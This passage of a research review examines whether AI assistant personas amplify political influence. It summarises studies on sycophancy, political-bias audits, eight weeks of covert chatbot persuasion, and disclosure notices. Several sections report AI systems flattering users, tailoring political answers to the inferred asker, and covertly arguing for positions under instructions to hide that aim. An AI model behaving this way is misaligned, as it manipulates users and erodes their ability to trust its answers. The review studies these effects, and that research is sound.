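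Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of this shift, while becoming more certain of one's views did not explain it. This fits the idea that a pleasant relationship brings people back without first convincing them of anything. However, the researchers randomised the AI's behaviour and not the feeling of being understood, so the feeling could be a by-product rather than a cause. Sycophancy is also hard to use for persuasion, because changing someone's mind means disagreeing with them at some point. Ada could win the café owner's goodwill by agreeing with her about suppliers, landlords and staff, and then disagree with her about wages, but the experiment didn't test whether the goodwill would survive the disagreement.

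### When friendliness lowers trust

Some attempts to build a bond seem to put people off. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a chatbot and a user, playing both parts. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as telling users their feelings are normal, claiming to have emotions or a body, or using terms of endearment. In others, it either had no special instructions, as a neutral comparison, or did something unfriendly, such as dismissing the user's view.

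The researchers then asked 628 Americans to judge the chatbots, and later 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. Both groups liked the companion-like chatbots less than the neutral ones and trusted them less to be competent and reliable. The larger group also found them less human. The reactions were stronger among women, older people and people who rarely used AI.

This goes against the persona view's assumption that human-like behaviour leads to trust, and it agrees with the drop in attachment at Kirk and colleagues' highest setting. But the judges were reading somebody else's conversation. They might cringe at a chatbot calling someone "honey" even if the person in the conversation found it comforting. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who talked to the AI themselves liked the friendlier versions more. The simulated conversations also lasted only four to eight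 turns, which was too short for familiarity to develop.

### From reliance to political opinion

If reliance on a friendly AI did carry over to politics, experiments with one conversation would underestimate a persona's influence. Their small or undetectable effects would be weak evidence about people who have used an assistant for years. The gap between a friendly assistant and an impersonal tool would grow with use, and any tilt in the assistant's values would affect loyal users most, since they would encounter it most often. The moderately friendly manner of ordinary assistants might also matter more than the effusive manner of a dedicated companion app.

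The 2.71-point gain in reliance that Kirk and colleagues found is weak evidence that weeks of contact with a friendly AI add influence. Judging from the precision of their other comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.2 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. They also compared friendly versions with deliberately cold ones, and the gain over a plain, polite AI may be smaller.

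The measure doesn't directly capture political influence. It combines how strongly users agree that they wanted to talk to the AI about "problems or decisions" between sessions and that they used its information or acted on its advice that week. The owner could agree strongly with both statements because Ada had helped her plan a menu, yet still ignore its views on wages.

By a rough calculation, friendliness might have little effect on a user's political opinions through reliance. The trial's figures imply that friendliness's 2.71-point effect on reliance is about 0.1 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of reliance moved political opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, friendliness would move opinion by 0.01 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point on the minimum-wage scale. The 0.1 figure for reliance's effect on opinion is invented, and is the same one used earlier for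 trust. Even if a standard deviation of reliance moved opinion by a full standard deviation, which seems far too much, friendliness would move it by about 2.6 points.

The calculation leaves out any direct effect of attachment, which rose more than reliance did, and any growth over periods longer than a month. It also assumes that friendliness is what makes people rely on an AI, but other things may matter more. In the flood experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people's knowledge of AI and their agreeableness predicted reliance on the assistant, while its warmth and tailoring did not. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI 8.61 points more than people who debated policy, and this gap widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The 8.61-point difference was about three times as large as the difference between the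 friendly and reserved versions.

That difference points to a version of the relationship argument that the trial could not test. Politics may be a poor subject for forming a bond with an AI, but someone could form the bond over other things and later ask the AI about politics. The café owner might talk to Ada about her marriage and debts for a month before asking about the minimum wage. Kirk and colleagues kept each participant to either emotional or political conversations throughout, so none of them made that switch.

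## What a political slant does in everyday use, and whether a persona magnifies it

Most chatbots in persuasion experiments are instructed to change people's minds, but Ada is not. If it moves the café owner towards supporting a higher minimum wage, the reason is a value tilt. Its answers may dwell on the gains to low-paid workers, or leave the forecast of job losses until last. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, distinguishes this everyday behaviour, in which a model keeps to a stance, from active persuasion. How much a persona could magnify a tilt depends partly on how strong the tilt is and how often users encounter it.

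### Measuring a tilt

Many researchers measure a model's political slant by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and places the respondent on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. Models usually score on the left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists several such results. In 2024, Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 models, and most of the answers were left of centre. Yang and colleagues found that 76% of 43 models preferred the Democratic side in that year's US presidential race. Promptfoo scored leading models on 2,500 political statements in 2025 and placed all of them left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

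*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a more recent audit, raises doubts about what these scores mean. It gave six leading models three tests: the Political Compass Test, a set of 25 questions that the Pew Research Center uses to sort Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which the typical answers of each party's supporters are known. All six models leaned left on all three, but their answers shifted a lot when the prompt indicated that the user was a conservative Republican. The paper attributes this to models adapting to whoever seems to be asking. If so, part of the usual left-leaning score may reflect a guess about the kind of person who gives political questionnaires to an AI.

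How the test is given matters too. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 versions, which varied the language, the instructions, the order of the options and the answer format, among other things. Most of the models scored as libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected the score. Two researchers could therefore test the same model and reach noticeably different conclusions about its politics.

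AI companies tend to prefer a different kind of test, which checks whether a model treats mirror-image requests alike. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare their quality. On October 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99% on its own test of this kind. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, found that the announcement didn't include the number of pairs, the grader or a margin of error. The site then ran 36 pairs of its own. A judge model from outside Anthropic rated the two Claude models in the site's test as even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Repeated tests gave stronger evidence of uneven answers from GPT-6 Luna than from the one Claude pair that the site retested.

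With only 36 pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so this small test can neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's result is also compatible with the questionnaires, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still choose the left-leaning option when it must pick one. Neither method closely resembles what the café owner does. She asks an open question, which has no opposing version to compare it with, and any tilt would appear in which studies Ada mentions and in what order.

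### What voters got from ChatGPT before the midterms

Most audits also query models through code, without the memory, company instructions and other features of the product that people use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) instead tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, just before the US midterm elections, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each user's account. Some were about the Senate candidates' positions or the effects of tariffs, and others were about whom to vote for.

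The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which setting had produced it. The repeats are necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so two answers can differ in slant by chance. The researchers therefore took the average gap between answers with different settings and subtracted the average gap between answers with the same setting. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the ratings with memory and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the ratings without it, this can be written as:

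$$\frac{|P_1-T_1|+|P_1-T_2|+|P_2-T_1|+|P_2-T_2|}{4}-\frac{|P_1-P_2|+|T_1-T_2|}{2}$$

Suppose the two answers with memory score −2 and −1, and the two without it both score 0. On average, answers from different settings differ by 1.5 points and answers from the same setting differ by 0.5, so memory accounts for 1 point.

The real effect was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Moving towards a user's party doesn't always make an answer less balanced, although the researchers describe personalised answers as more slanted. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the score from −1.5 to 0. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, it moved the score from 0 to −3, and ChatGPT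 recommended the Democratic candidate.

The judges found only 2 such open recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the difference seems to come from what the answers emphasise. A user would find that hard to notice because she sees only her own version.

Memory is part of a persona, so the audit is evidence that at least one feature of a persona can change the political content of a real product's answers. But the results are preliminary, and nobody measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Turning memory off also doesn't make ChatGPT impersonal, or even make the user anonymous, because the model can often still see the user's name and approximate location.

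The Algorithms+Elections Project also collected estimates of how many people could come across such answers. A Pew survey found that 8% of US adults have used AI for election-related information, while a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found 40%. The gap is partly due to how the question was worded. In addition, 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI-written summaries in search results. These summaries are impersonal tools, yet they may well expose more people to a language model's political slant than any assistant with a persona does.

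### Eight weeks of quiet argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) measured how a slanted chatbot affects opinions in ordinary use. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified version. The third also used an unmodified version, but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

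The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On the minimum-wage scale used earlier, those effects would be 0.85 and 9 points. On a question with two possible answers, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

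The effect is an average, so it could be small because the policy seldom came up or because the chatbot argued weakly when it did. For example, if one user in eleven had an exchange as persuasive as the open conversation and the other ten never mentioned the policy, the average effect would be about 0.033 standard deviations, almost the same as the measured one. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for predicting the effect in the last weeks of an election campaign, when many more people ask about politics.

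Some indirect evidence suggests that politics rarely comes up. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that classed 28.8% as practical guidance, 24.4% as seeking information and 23.9% as writing. Political questions presumably fall mostly under seeking information, which also covers many other topics. In the paper's own sample of 625 active users, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use.

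The estimate of 0.034 is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about 0.085 standard deviations without adjusting for people's earlier opinions. The true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate, although adjusting would narrow this range. Timing may also explain part of the contrast with the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

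It is hard to say whether Kalla's chatbot would influence users more than an ordinary assistant with a political slant. The chatbot deliberately opposed each user's view, which probably has a stronger influence than an accidental slant. But it did so on a single policy, while an ordinary assistant's slant could affect its answers about taxes, policing and immigration. Small shifts in a user's views on each of these might add up to a change in party preference, which an experiment on one policy can't detect.

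Kalla also did not vary the persona. Everyone used a chatbot, and no group got the same slant from an impersonal page. The experiment does give a rough idea of the size of the effect that a persona might magnify.

### A simple model

A rough way to combine these pieces is to multiply them:

$$\text{total shift} = N \times x \times t \times e \times s$$

$N$ is the number of people reached, and $x$ is the number of times each gets an answer on the political topic. The tilt, $t$, runs from 0 for balanced answers to 1 for answers as one-sided as those of an openly persuasive chatbot. $e$ is the effect of one completely one-sided exposure, and $s$ is the share of that effect that lasts until the day that matters, such as an election.

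The model resembles the framework of Chen and colleagues, who follow the political scientist John Zaller in separating receiving a message from accepting it, which can only happen afterwards. $N$ and $x$ concern receiving the message, and the other terms mostly concern what happens after that.

Suppose 10 million people use Ada, each asks about the minimum wage twice, and Ada's answers have a tilt of 0.1. Suppose also that $e$ is 9 points, as in Kalla's open conversation, and $s$ is 0.4, about the share of GPT-4o's effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after a month. The average user then moves by 2 × 0.1 × 9 × 0.4 = 0.72 points. That is close to the 0.85 points from Kalla's hidden persuasion, but many other combinations of numbers would also give a result close to 0.85.

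| Version of Ada | Exposures per person | Effect of a one-sided exposure | Average shift | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2 | 9 | 0.72 | 7.2 million points |
| Persona makes each exposure 20% more effective | 2 | 10.8 | 0.86 | 8.6 million |
| Persona doubles use | 4 | 9 | 1.44 | 14.4 million |
| Persona does both | 4 | 10.8 | 1.73 | 17.3 million |

When influence is calculated as use multiplied by effectiveness, the same percentage increase in either has the same effect. A persona that made people ask 20% more political questions would therefore add as much influence as one that made each answer 20% more persuasive. Doubling use would add five times as much as either, because it is a 100% increase.

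The comparison changes if repeated exposures have less effect. If each exposure works half as well as the one before, two are worth 1.5 fresh ones and four are worth 1.875. Doubling use would then increase the average shift by only 25%, from 0.54 to 0.675 points, while a persona that made each exposure 20% more effective would increase it to 0.648. Anyone who believes that personas matter mainly because they keep people talking has to assume that later conversations still offer something new.

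In this model, if the tilt is zero, the product is zero, however much people like Ada. Warmth has no political direction of its own, so it can influence users' politics only by magnifying a slant in the content or creating one.

### Making each answer count for more

Experiments that changed the speaker but kept the arguments the same mostly found small or undetectable differences, though most were too imprecise to rule out a 20% gain. The persona in those experiments argued openly for one side, and the effect may be different when the slant is slight. If users see nothing to resist in a slightly slanted answer, they may accept it from any source, and a persona would add little. Or they may accept it from Ada without checking, but check it when it comes from a page. No study seems to have compared slanted and balanced answers both with and without a persona, so either is possible.

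Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's position, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so trying to change it is pointless.

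If that is right, a persona could backfire. The more Ada seems to hold opinions that a good argument might change, the more the café owner may want to argue and the less she may be persuaded. However, Ballot and colleagues found that people who knew they were talking to an AI were persuaded less on vaccine conspiracy theories. Exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and people may be more willing to argue back at a machine about something they care about. Both studies also compared an AI with a supposed human, a bigger difference than the one between Ada and a plain text box.

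A field experiment is unlikely to settle soon whether a persona magnifies the effect of a political slant. If a persona made Kalla's hidden persuasion 20% more effective, the effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.041 standard deviations. Without adjusting for earlier opinions, an experiment would need roughly 340,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An AI company could run an experiment that large on its own users, but few academics could.

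### Bringing people back

A persona could also expose users to a political slant more often, by making them want to come back. Friendly behaviour creates some attachment. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, participants who got a sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than other participants rated theirs, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues didn't count how often people came back, and their participants were discussing personal conflicts rather than politics.

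More use does not necessarily mean more political exposure. If the café owner starts talking to Ada every evening about her marriage, her total use may double while she still asks only two questions about wages. In the model, $x$ would not change. The extra conversations would matter politically only if politics came up in them, or if they led her to ask Ada instead of using a search page the next time she had a political question.

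People who use an AI assistant heavily may hear fewer opinions from friends and colleagues, which would give them less to weigh a slanted answer against. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group interacted with more people in person and spent more time socialising, and many said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. The experiment didn't measure political views, though. The effect also came mostly from people who used AI for practical tasks, so a terse tool that did the work equally well might reduce their contact with colleagues just as much.

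### When warmth changes the content

A persona may also alter what a model says. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies that had been rewritten to sound warmer. They instructed the rewriting model to use empathy, reassurance and informal language, as if talking to a trusted friend, but to keep every factual detail unchanged. The models trained on these replies still became less reliable and more sycophantic.

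This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona changes a model's style but not its content. It fits what Marks and colleagues suggest, that training on one trait changes a model's estimate of the whole character it is playing. A model that has learned to write like a close friend may also have learned that close friends don't like to contradict each other. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector had a similar side effect, making their AI more sycophantic as it became friendlier.

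Explicitly political personas also change content, but not predictably. Chatterjee found that instructing a model to take on a political role measurably affected its performance on other tasks. The effects varied between tasks and datasets, so they didn't simply follow from the role's position on the political compass. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how chatbot personas vary in bias, sycophancy or manipulation.

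If warmth mainly produces sycophancy, it will reinforce people's opinions more than it changes their minds. Suppose the café owner starts at 40 on a scale of support for a higher minimum wage, and the low-paid cleaner starts at 60. The table compares a slant towards higher wages, which moves each of them up 2 points, with sycophancy, which moves each of them 2 points further in the direction they already lean.

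| | Café owner | Cleaner | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Tilt only | 42 | 62 | 52 | 20 |
| Sycophancy only | 38 | 62 | 50 | 24 |
| Both | 40 | 64 | 52 | 24 |

A warm, sycophantic assistant with a political slant shifts users' average view no more than a cold one with the same slant. But it has no effect on the owner, whom a campaign for higher wages would need to win over, and twice the cold one's effect on the cleaner, who already agreed. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

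Real cases may be less symmetrical. If most of an assistant's users are on one side, sycophancy also moves the average. Reinforcement can also affect an election without changing anyone's preferred candidate, if it makes supporters more likely to vote, donate or sign a petition. The Princeton result matches the third row of the table, since memory moved answers towards the Democrats for Democrats and towards the Republicans for Republicans. But the answers moved only 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, and any change in opinions would presumably be even smaller.

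### Small shifts and large numbers

People who worry about value tilt argue that even small effects on each user can add up, because a tilt moves everyone the same way. By contrast, when a million people misremember a statistic, their errors go in different directions and largely cancel out. Campaign advertisements from two parties also partly cancel out. If the leading models all lean left, as the questionnaires suggest, a user who switches to a competitor gets much the same tilt.

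Kalla's result can be used to estimate how many people a political slant could affect. In a state with five million voters, 40% of whom use AI for election information, a shift of 1 percentage point among those users would change the position of 20,000 people on one policy. If only 8% use it, the number is 4,000. A persona that made the slant 20% more effective would add 4,000 people in the first case and 800 in the second. Some elections are decided by smaller margins, but changing someone's mind about one economic policy rarely changes their vote. These figures also come from a chatbot that deliberately argued with its users for eight weeks.

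Sceptics point out that no one has observed much AI persuasion outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the 2026 midterms as its main example. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, the Republicans should have beaten their polls.

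Chatbots did little better. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes persuade them. According to Tadepalli, 1.7% of the voters targeted by one such campaign replied, and 10% to 20% of those, or about two or three of every thousand targeted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Covert foreign operations have also struggled to find an audience. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

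Both Tadepalli and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argue that a shortage of attention limits how much AI persuades people. An AI can out-argue champion debaters, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, but only when researchers have paid people to listen. Simon considers it easy for an AI to be persuasive but difficult for it to get someone's attention.

This helps explain why campaign chatbots failed, but it offers less reassurance about assistants. A campaign has to interrupt people, whereas the café owner opens Ada herself and asks. In the model's terms, the midterm examples show that $N$ and $x$ are small for campaigns, but they can be much larger for a popular assistant. If people stay with an assistant because they like its persona, the persona solves the campaigns' problem of getting people to engage.

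Election results are also a poor way to detect whether an assistant has shifted votes. A shift of half a point couldn't be distinguished from a polling error of four points. And an assistant that influenced people gradually over a year would change their answers to pollsters as well as their votes, so the polls would still match the result.

Kalla's experiment is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the midterms are. Its participants were already using the chatbot, so it didn't have to win their attention, and it was trying to persuade them. Even so, eight weeks of use moved opinion on the policy less than a tenth as much as one open conversation did.

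## Whether less human-like interfaces reduce influence

Some researchers want assistants to seem less human. They propose removing an assistant's name, its greeting and its use of "I", which would make it more like a plain text box. If a persona adds political influence, these changes should remove the added influence, but hardly anyone has tested whether they do. There is better evidence for telling users what a chatbot's operator has instructed it to do, while leaving the chatbot's manner unchanged.

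### The proposal and its reasons

Proposals to make computers seem less human are older than language models. In 1993, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recommended that computers avoid the word "I". *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reviews later concerns about human-like systems. A system that seems empathetic may lead people to reveal private information or depend on it emotionally. If it seems to think, people may overestimate what it can do and so rely on it too much.

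*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) points out that a chat window usually shows only one answer, although a language model picks its words partly at random and could give many different answers to the same question. Users may therefore conclude that the model is sure of that answer, as a human expert might be.

The best argument for making interfaces less human-like when they answer political questions is probably that human-like cues are misleading evidence. When a neighbour says she worries about small businesses, the café owner learns something about the neighbour's motives. The owner learns much less from the same sentence in Ada's reply, because training and prompts can produce it whatever the rest of the answer is like. If Ada left the sentence out, the owner would lose no facts about wages and would have one less bad reason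 to agree.

### Twenty-eight ways to sound less human

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues asked 350 Americans to rewrite AI-generated replies to seem less human. The replies came from 700 exchanges in public datasets. Two people assessed each exchange, and in about 80% of exchanges at least one of them found something human-like. The researchers used the rewrites and 20 earlier papers to list 28 kinds of change. The table applies some of them to invented lines from Ada.

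| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first person | "I found two studies on this." | "Two studies are relevant." |
| Remove empathy | "I'm sorry your costs are rising." | (nothing) |
| Remove opinions | "I'd lean towards a rise." | "Economists disagree about a rise." |
| Remove signs of a remembered past | "Last week you told me about your three employees." | "For a firm with three employees:" |
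| Remove interest in the user's views | "What do you think?" | (nothing) |
| Sound more mechanical | "Happy to help!" | "Request received." |

The list covers only text, but a designer can also change the chatbot's name and picture. The experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), for example, included a chatbot called "bot#156".

Some changes meant to make a system less human-like don't work as intended. One participant rewrote a system's claim that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say it was "a young AI" in those years, which still gives the system a life story. Other participants thought that responding to a user at all was human-like, and designers can't remove that from an assistant.

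The list also mixes changes in manner with changes in content. Removing "I" leaves the arguments as they were, but participants also cut advice, opinions and information that the user hadn't asked for, and they sometimes added sources. If a version of Ada with all these changes persuaded fewer people, either the missing arguments or the missing persona could be the reason.

### Tests on trust and on opinion

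Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues found that only 5 of 11 earlier papers proposing changes to a system's output had tested whether the changes made it seem less human. Tests of the effect on trust are more recent. In the largest, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talked to GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food.

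The researchers independently varied two sets of cues. In the first set, the human-like chatbot had a local equivalent of the name "Alex" and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The plain chatbot had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The second set varied sociability, making the chatbot either warm and curious about the user or mainly factual.

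People rated the version with both human-like packages 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the version with neither, but they didn't see it as significantly more competent or intelligent. In a game with real incentives that measured trust, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The two versions received practically the same amount, and an equivalence test ruled out differences of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

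The human-like version did increase engagement, by 0.25 standard deviations on a measure of how much people wrote. The chatbot also wrote more in that version, which may have drawn longer replies. If the same pattern held in politics, a plainer Ada would be used less but be about as convincing when people did use it. However, the study's conversations were about food, and may be a poor guide to political ones. The effects may also differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. Human-like cues raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan one of the human-like versions lowered it. Each version had only about 100 people per country, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions about any single country.

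Reminding people they are dealing with a machine may have a different effect from sounding like one. In the American part of their study, Anthis and colleagues found that readers liked a chatbot less and trusted its competence less when it said it was not human. How other people describe AI seems to matter little. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared human-like and plain descriptions of language models and concluded that the wording made no meaningful difference to how people saw them. However, most of its individual comparisons for language models were inconclusive, so an effect remains possible.

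Trust is an imperfect guide to influence, so the table sets the tests on trust beside those on political or related opinions.

| Change | What researchers measured | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer name, picture and tone, less warmth | Points entrusted to the AI | Practically no difference | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues |
| Disclaimers of being human | Readers' trust in its competence | Lower trust | Anthis and colleagues |
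| Ten answers instead of one | Trust | No significant difference among 19 people | Swoopes and colleagues |
| No praise or emojis | Decisions on a fictional city's budget | No detectable difference | Yazan and colleagues |
| Less conversational tone | Belief in conspiracy theories and similar claims | No significant difference | Boissin and colleagues |
| No talking avatar | Support for climate policies | No detectable difference | Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn |

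Most of the experiments on opinion were too small to rule out a modest effect. No study seems to have measured how removing only the word "I", or removing every human-like cue at once, affects people's political opinions.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Regulators have mostly chosen notices, a simpler measure than redesign. An identity disclosure tells users that they are dealing with an AI, and an intent disclosure tells them what position the AI is instructed to promote and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026.

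Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been relatively persuasive in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and reused the prompt for using facts and evidence from those experiments. The chatbot ran on a GPT-5.6 model, and each conversation could last from two to six exchanges. Everyone read that a campaign promoting the policy was contacting them.

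The chatbot was identical in all three groups, and the server that ran it never received information about who was in which group. Only the notice differed:

- The first group saw a chat window with no notice.
- The second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that the partner was a chatbot and not a person. They couldn't continue for ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message during the chat.
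- The third saw the same card with additions. It named the position the chatbot would promote, revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide this aim, and quoted those instructions. The banner also mentioned the aim.

| Notice | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

After adjustment for earlier opinions and the policy, the identity disclosure changed the chatbot's effect by 0.06 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, would be too small to matter. The 90% confidence interval, −1.97 to +2.08, is well inside those bounds, so the result passed their equivalence test. It would narrowly fail the stricter two-point standard applied earlier to Ada.

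The notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked afterwards, 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one that saw no notice, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the group without a notice remembered seeing one. Among those who saw only the identity disclosure, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so the failure wasn't due to people overlooking it.

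The intent disclosure reduced the effect by a further 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies and didn't clearly depend on whether people initially supported the policy. People who saw the disclosure mentally argued with the chatbot more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

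These results show that a chatbot can lose about half its influence when users learn its aim, even if its manner stays the same. No experiment has found nearly as large an effect from making a chatbot plainer. However, these results don't show that manner is unimportant, because no participant in this experiment got a plainer version.

The halving is approximate. Every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, so the 12.6 points are a change over time and might include some movement unrelated to the arguments. Some people who had just read that a chatbot would try to change their minds may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. The third card contained several pieces of information, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to such notices and that a dishonest operator could write a false one.

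Costello and colleagues tried a shorter warning in conversations about conspiracy theories and found that it made no clear difference, though their experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. People may also care less about a speaker's aim when judging whether something happened than when deciding what the government should do.

Intent disclosure has a more basic limit for an ordinary assistant. Ada may favour a higher minimum wage without anyone having told it to. If its value tilt comes from training data, its instructions contain no hidden aim, and a card quoting them in full would not warn the café owner about the tilt.

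### General warnings about AI

A general warning doesn't require the operator to admit anything. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning of this kind in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It told participants that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

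In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, though the interval just includes zero. A longer version, which also revealed the direction the AI would argue in, reduced it by 3.5 points. The difference between the two versions was far from significant, so the general warning may account for most of the reduction, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain from revealing the direction.

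Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). That figure depends on how the calculation combines very different topics. When they pooled the results in points instead, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. The warnings clearly reduced the change in opinion, but the 48% estimate may overstate the size of the reduction.

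A good warning would make people resist misleading arguments without making them ignore accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in generative AI (an estimated change of −0.8 points out of 100, interval −2.4 to +0.7), but they didn't test whether it also weakened accurate or beneficial persuasion. It might have, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about party bias made ChatGPT less successful at correcting economic misconceptions.

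*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more thorough instruction. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants acted as a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word and choosing replies that would earn a higher reward. Others watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked them to donate to a charity, asked them for money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel.

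Among the 274 participants, the odds of complying with the AI's requests were 42% lower after the tutorial. If half would have complied without it, about 37% would comply after it. The share who complied fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. The estimate is uncertain (the interval is 4% to 65% lower), the payments were imaginary, and none of the requests was political. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to produce general resistance, which could also weaken useful persuasion.

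The harm from added scepticism depends on what people use an assistant for. A café owner loses little by becoming more sceptical of a campaign's chatbot, but she could end up worse informed if she becomes equally sceptical of a correct answer about which workers the minimum wage covers.

### Several voices instead of one

A designer could add personas instead of removing the existing one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes showing several at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. It argues that a single polished answer hides disagreement and leaves users little to do, whereas competing answers make them compare. The café owner might see an employer's case against a higher minimum wage beside a cleaner's case for one, and would have to weigh them herself.

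There is little evidence that less human-like interfaces reduce influence. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* notes that researchers have mostly evaluated systems of this general kind with automated measures or expert ratings instead of testing them on users. It describes some encouraging results from chatbots that ask probing questions and withhold the answer. In one study with 94 students, such a chatbot improved scores for reflective thinking. But those chatbots still had a single voice, and the studies concerned learning, not politics.

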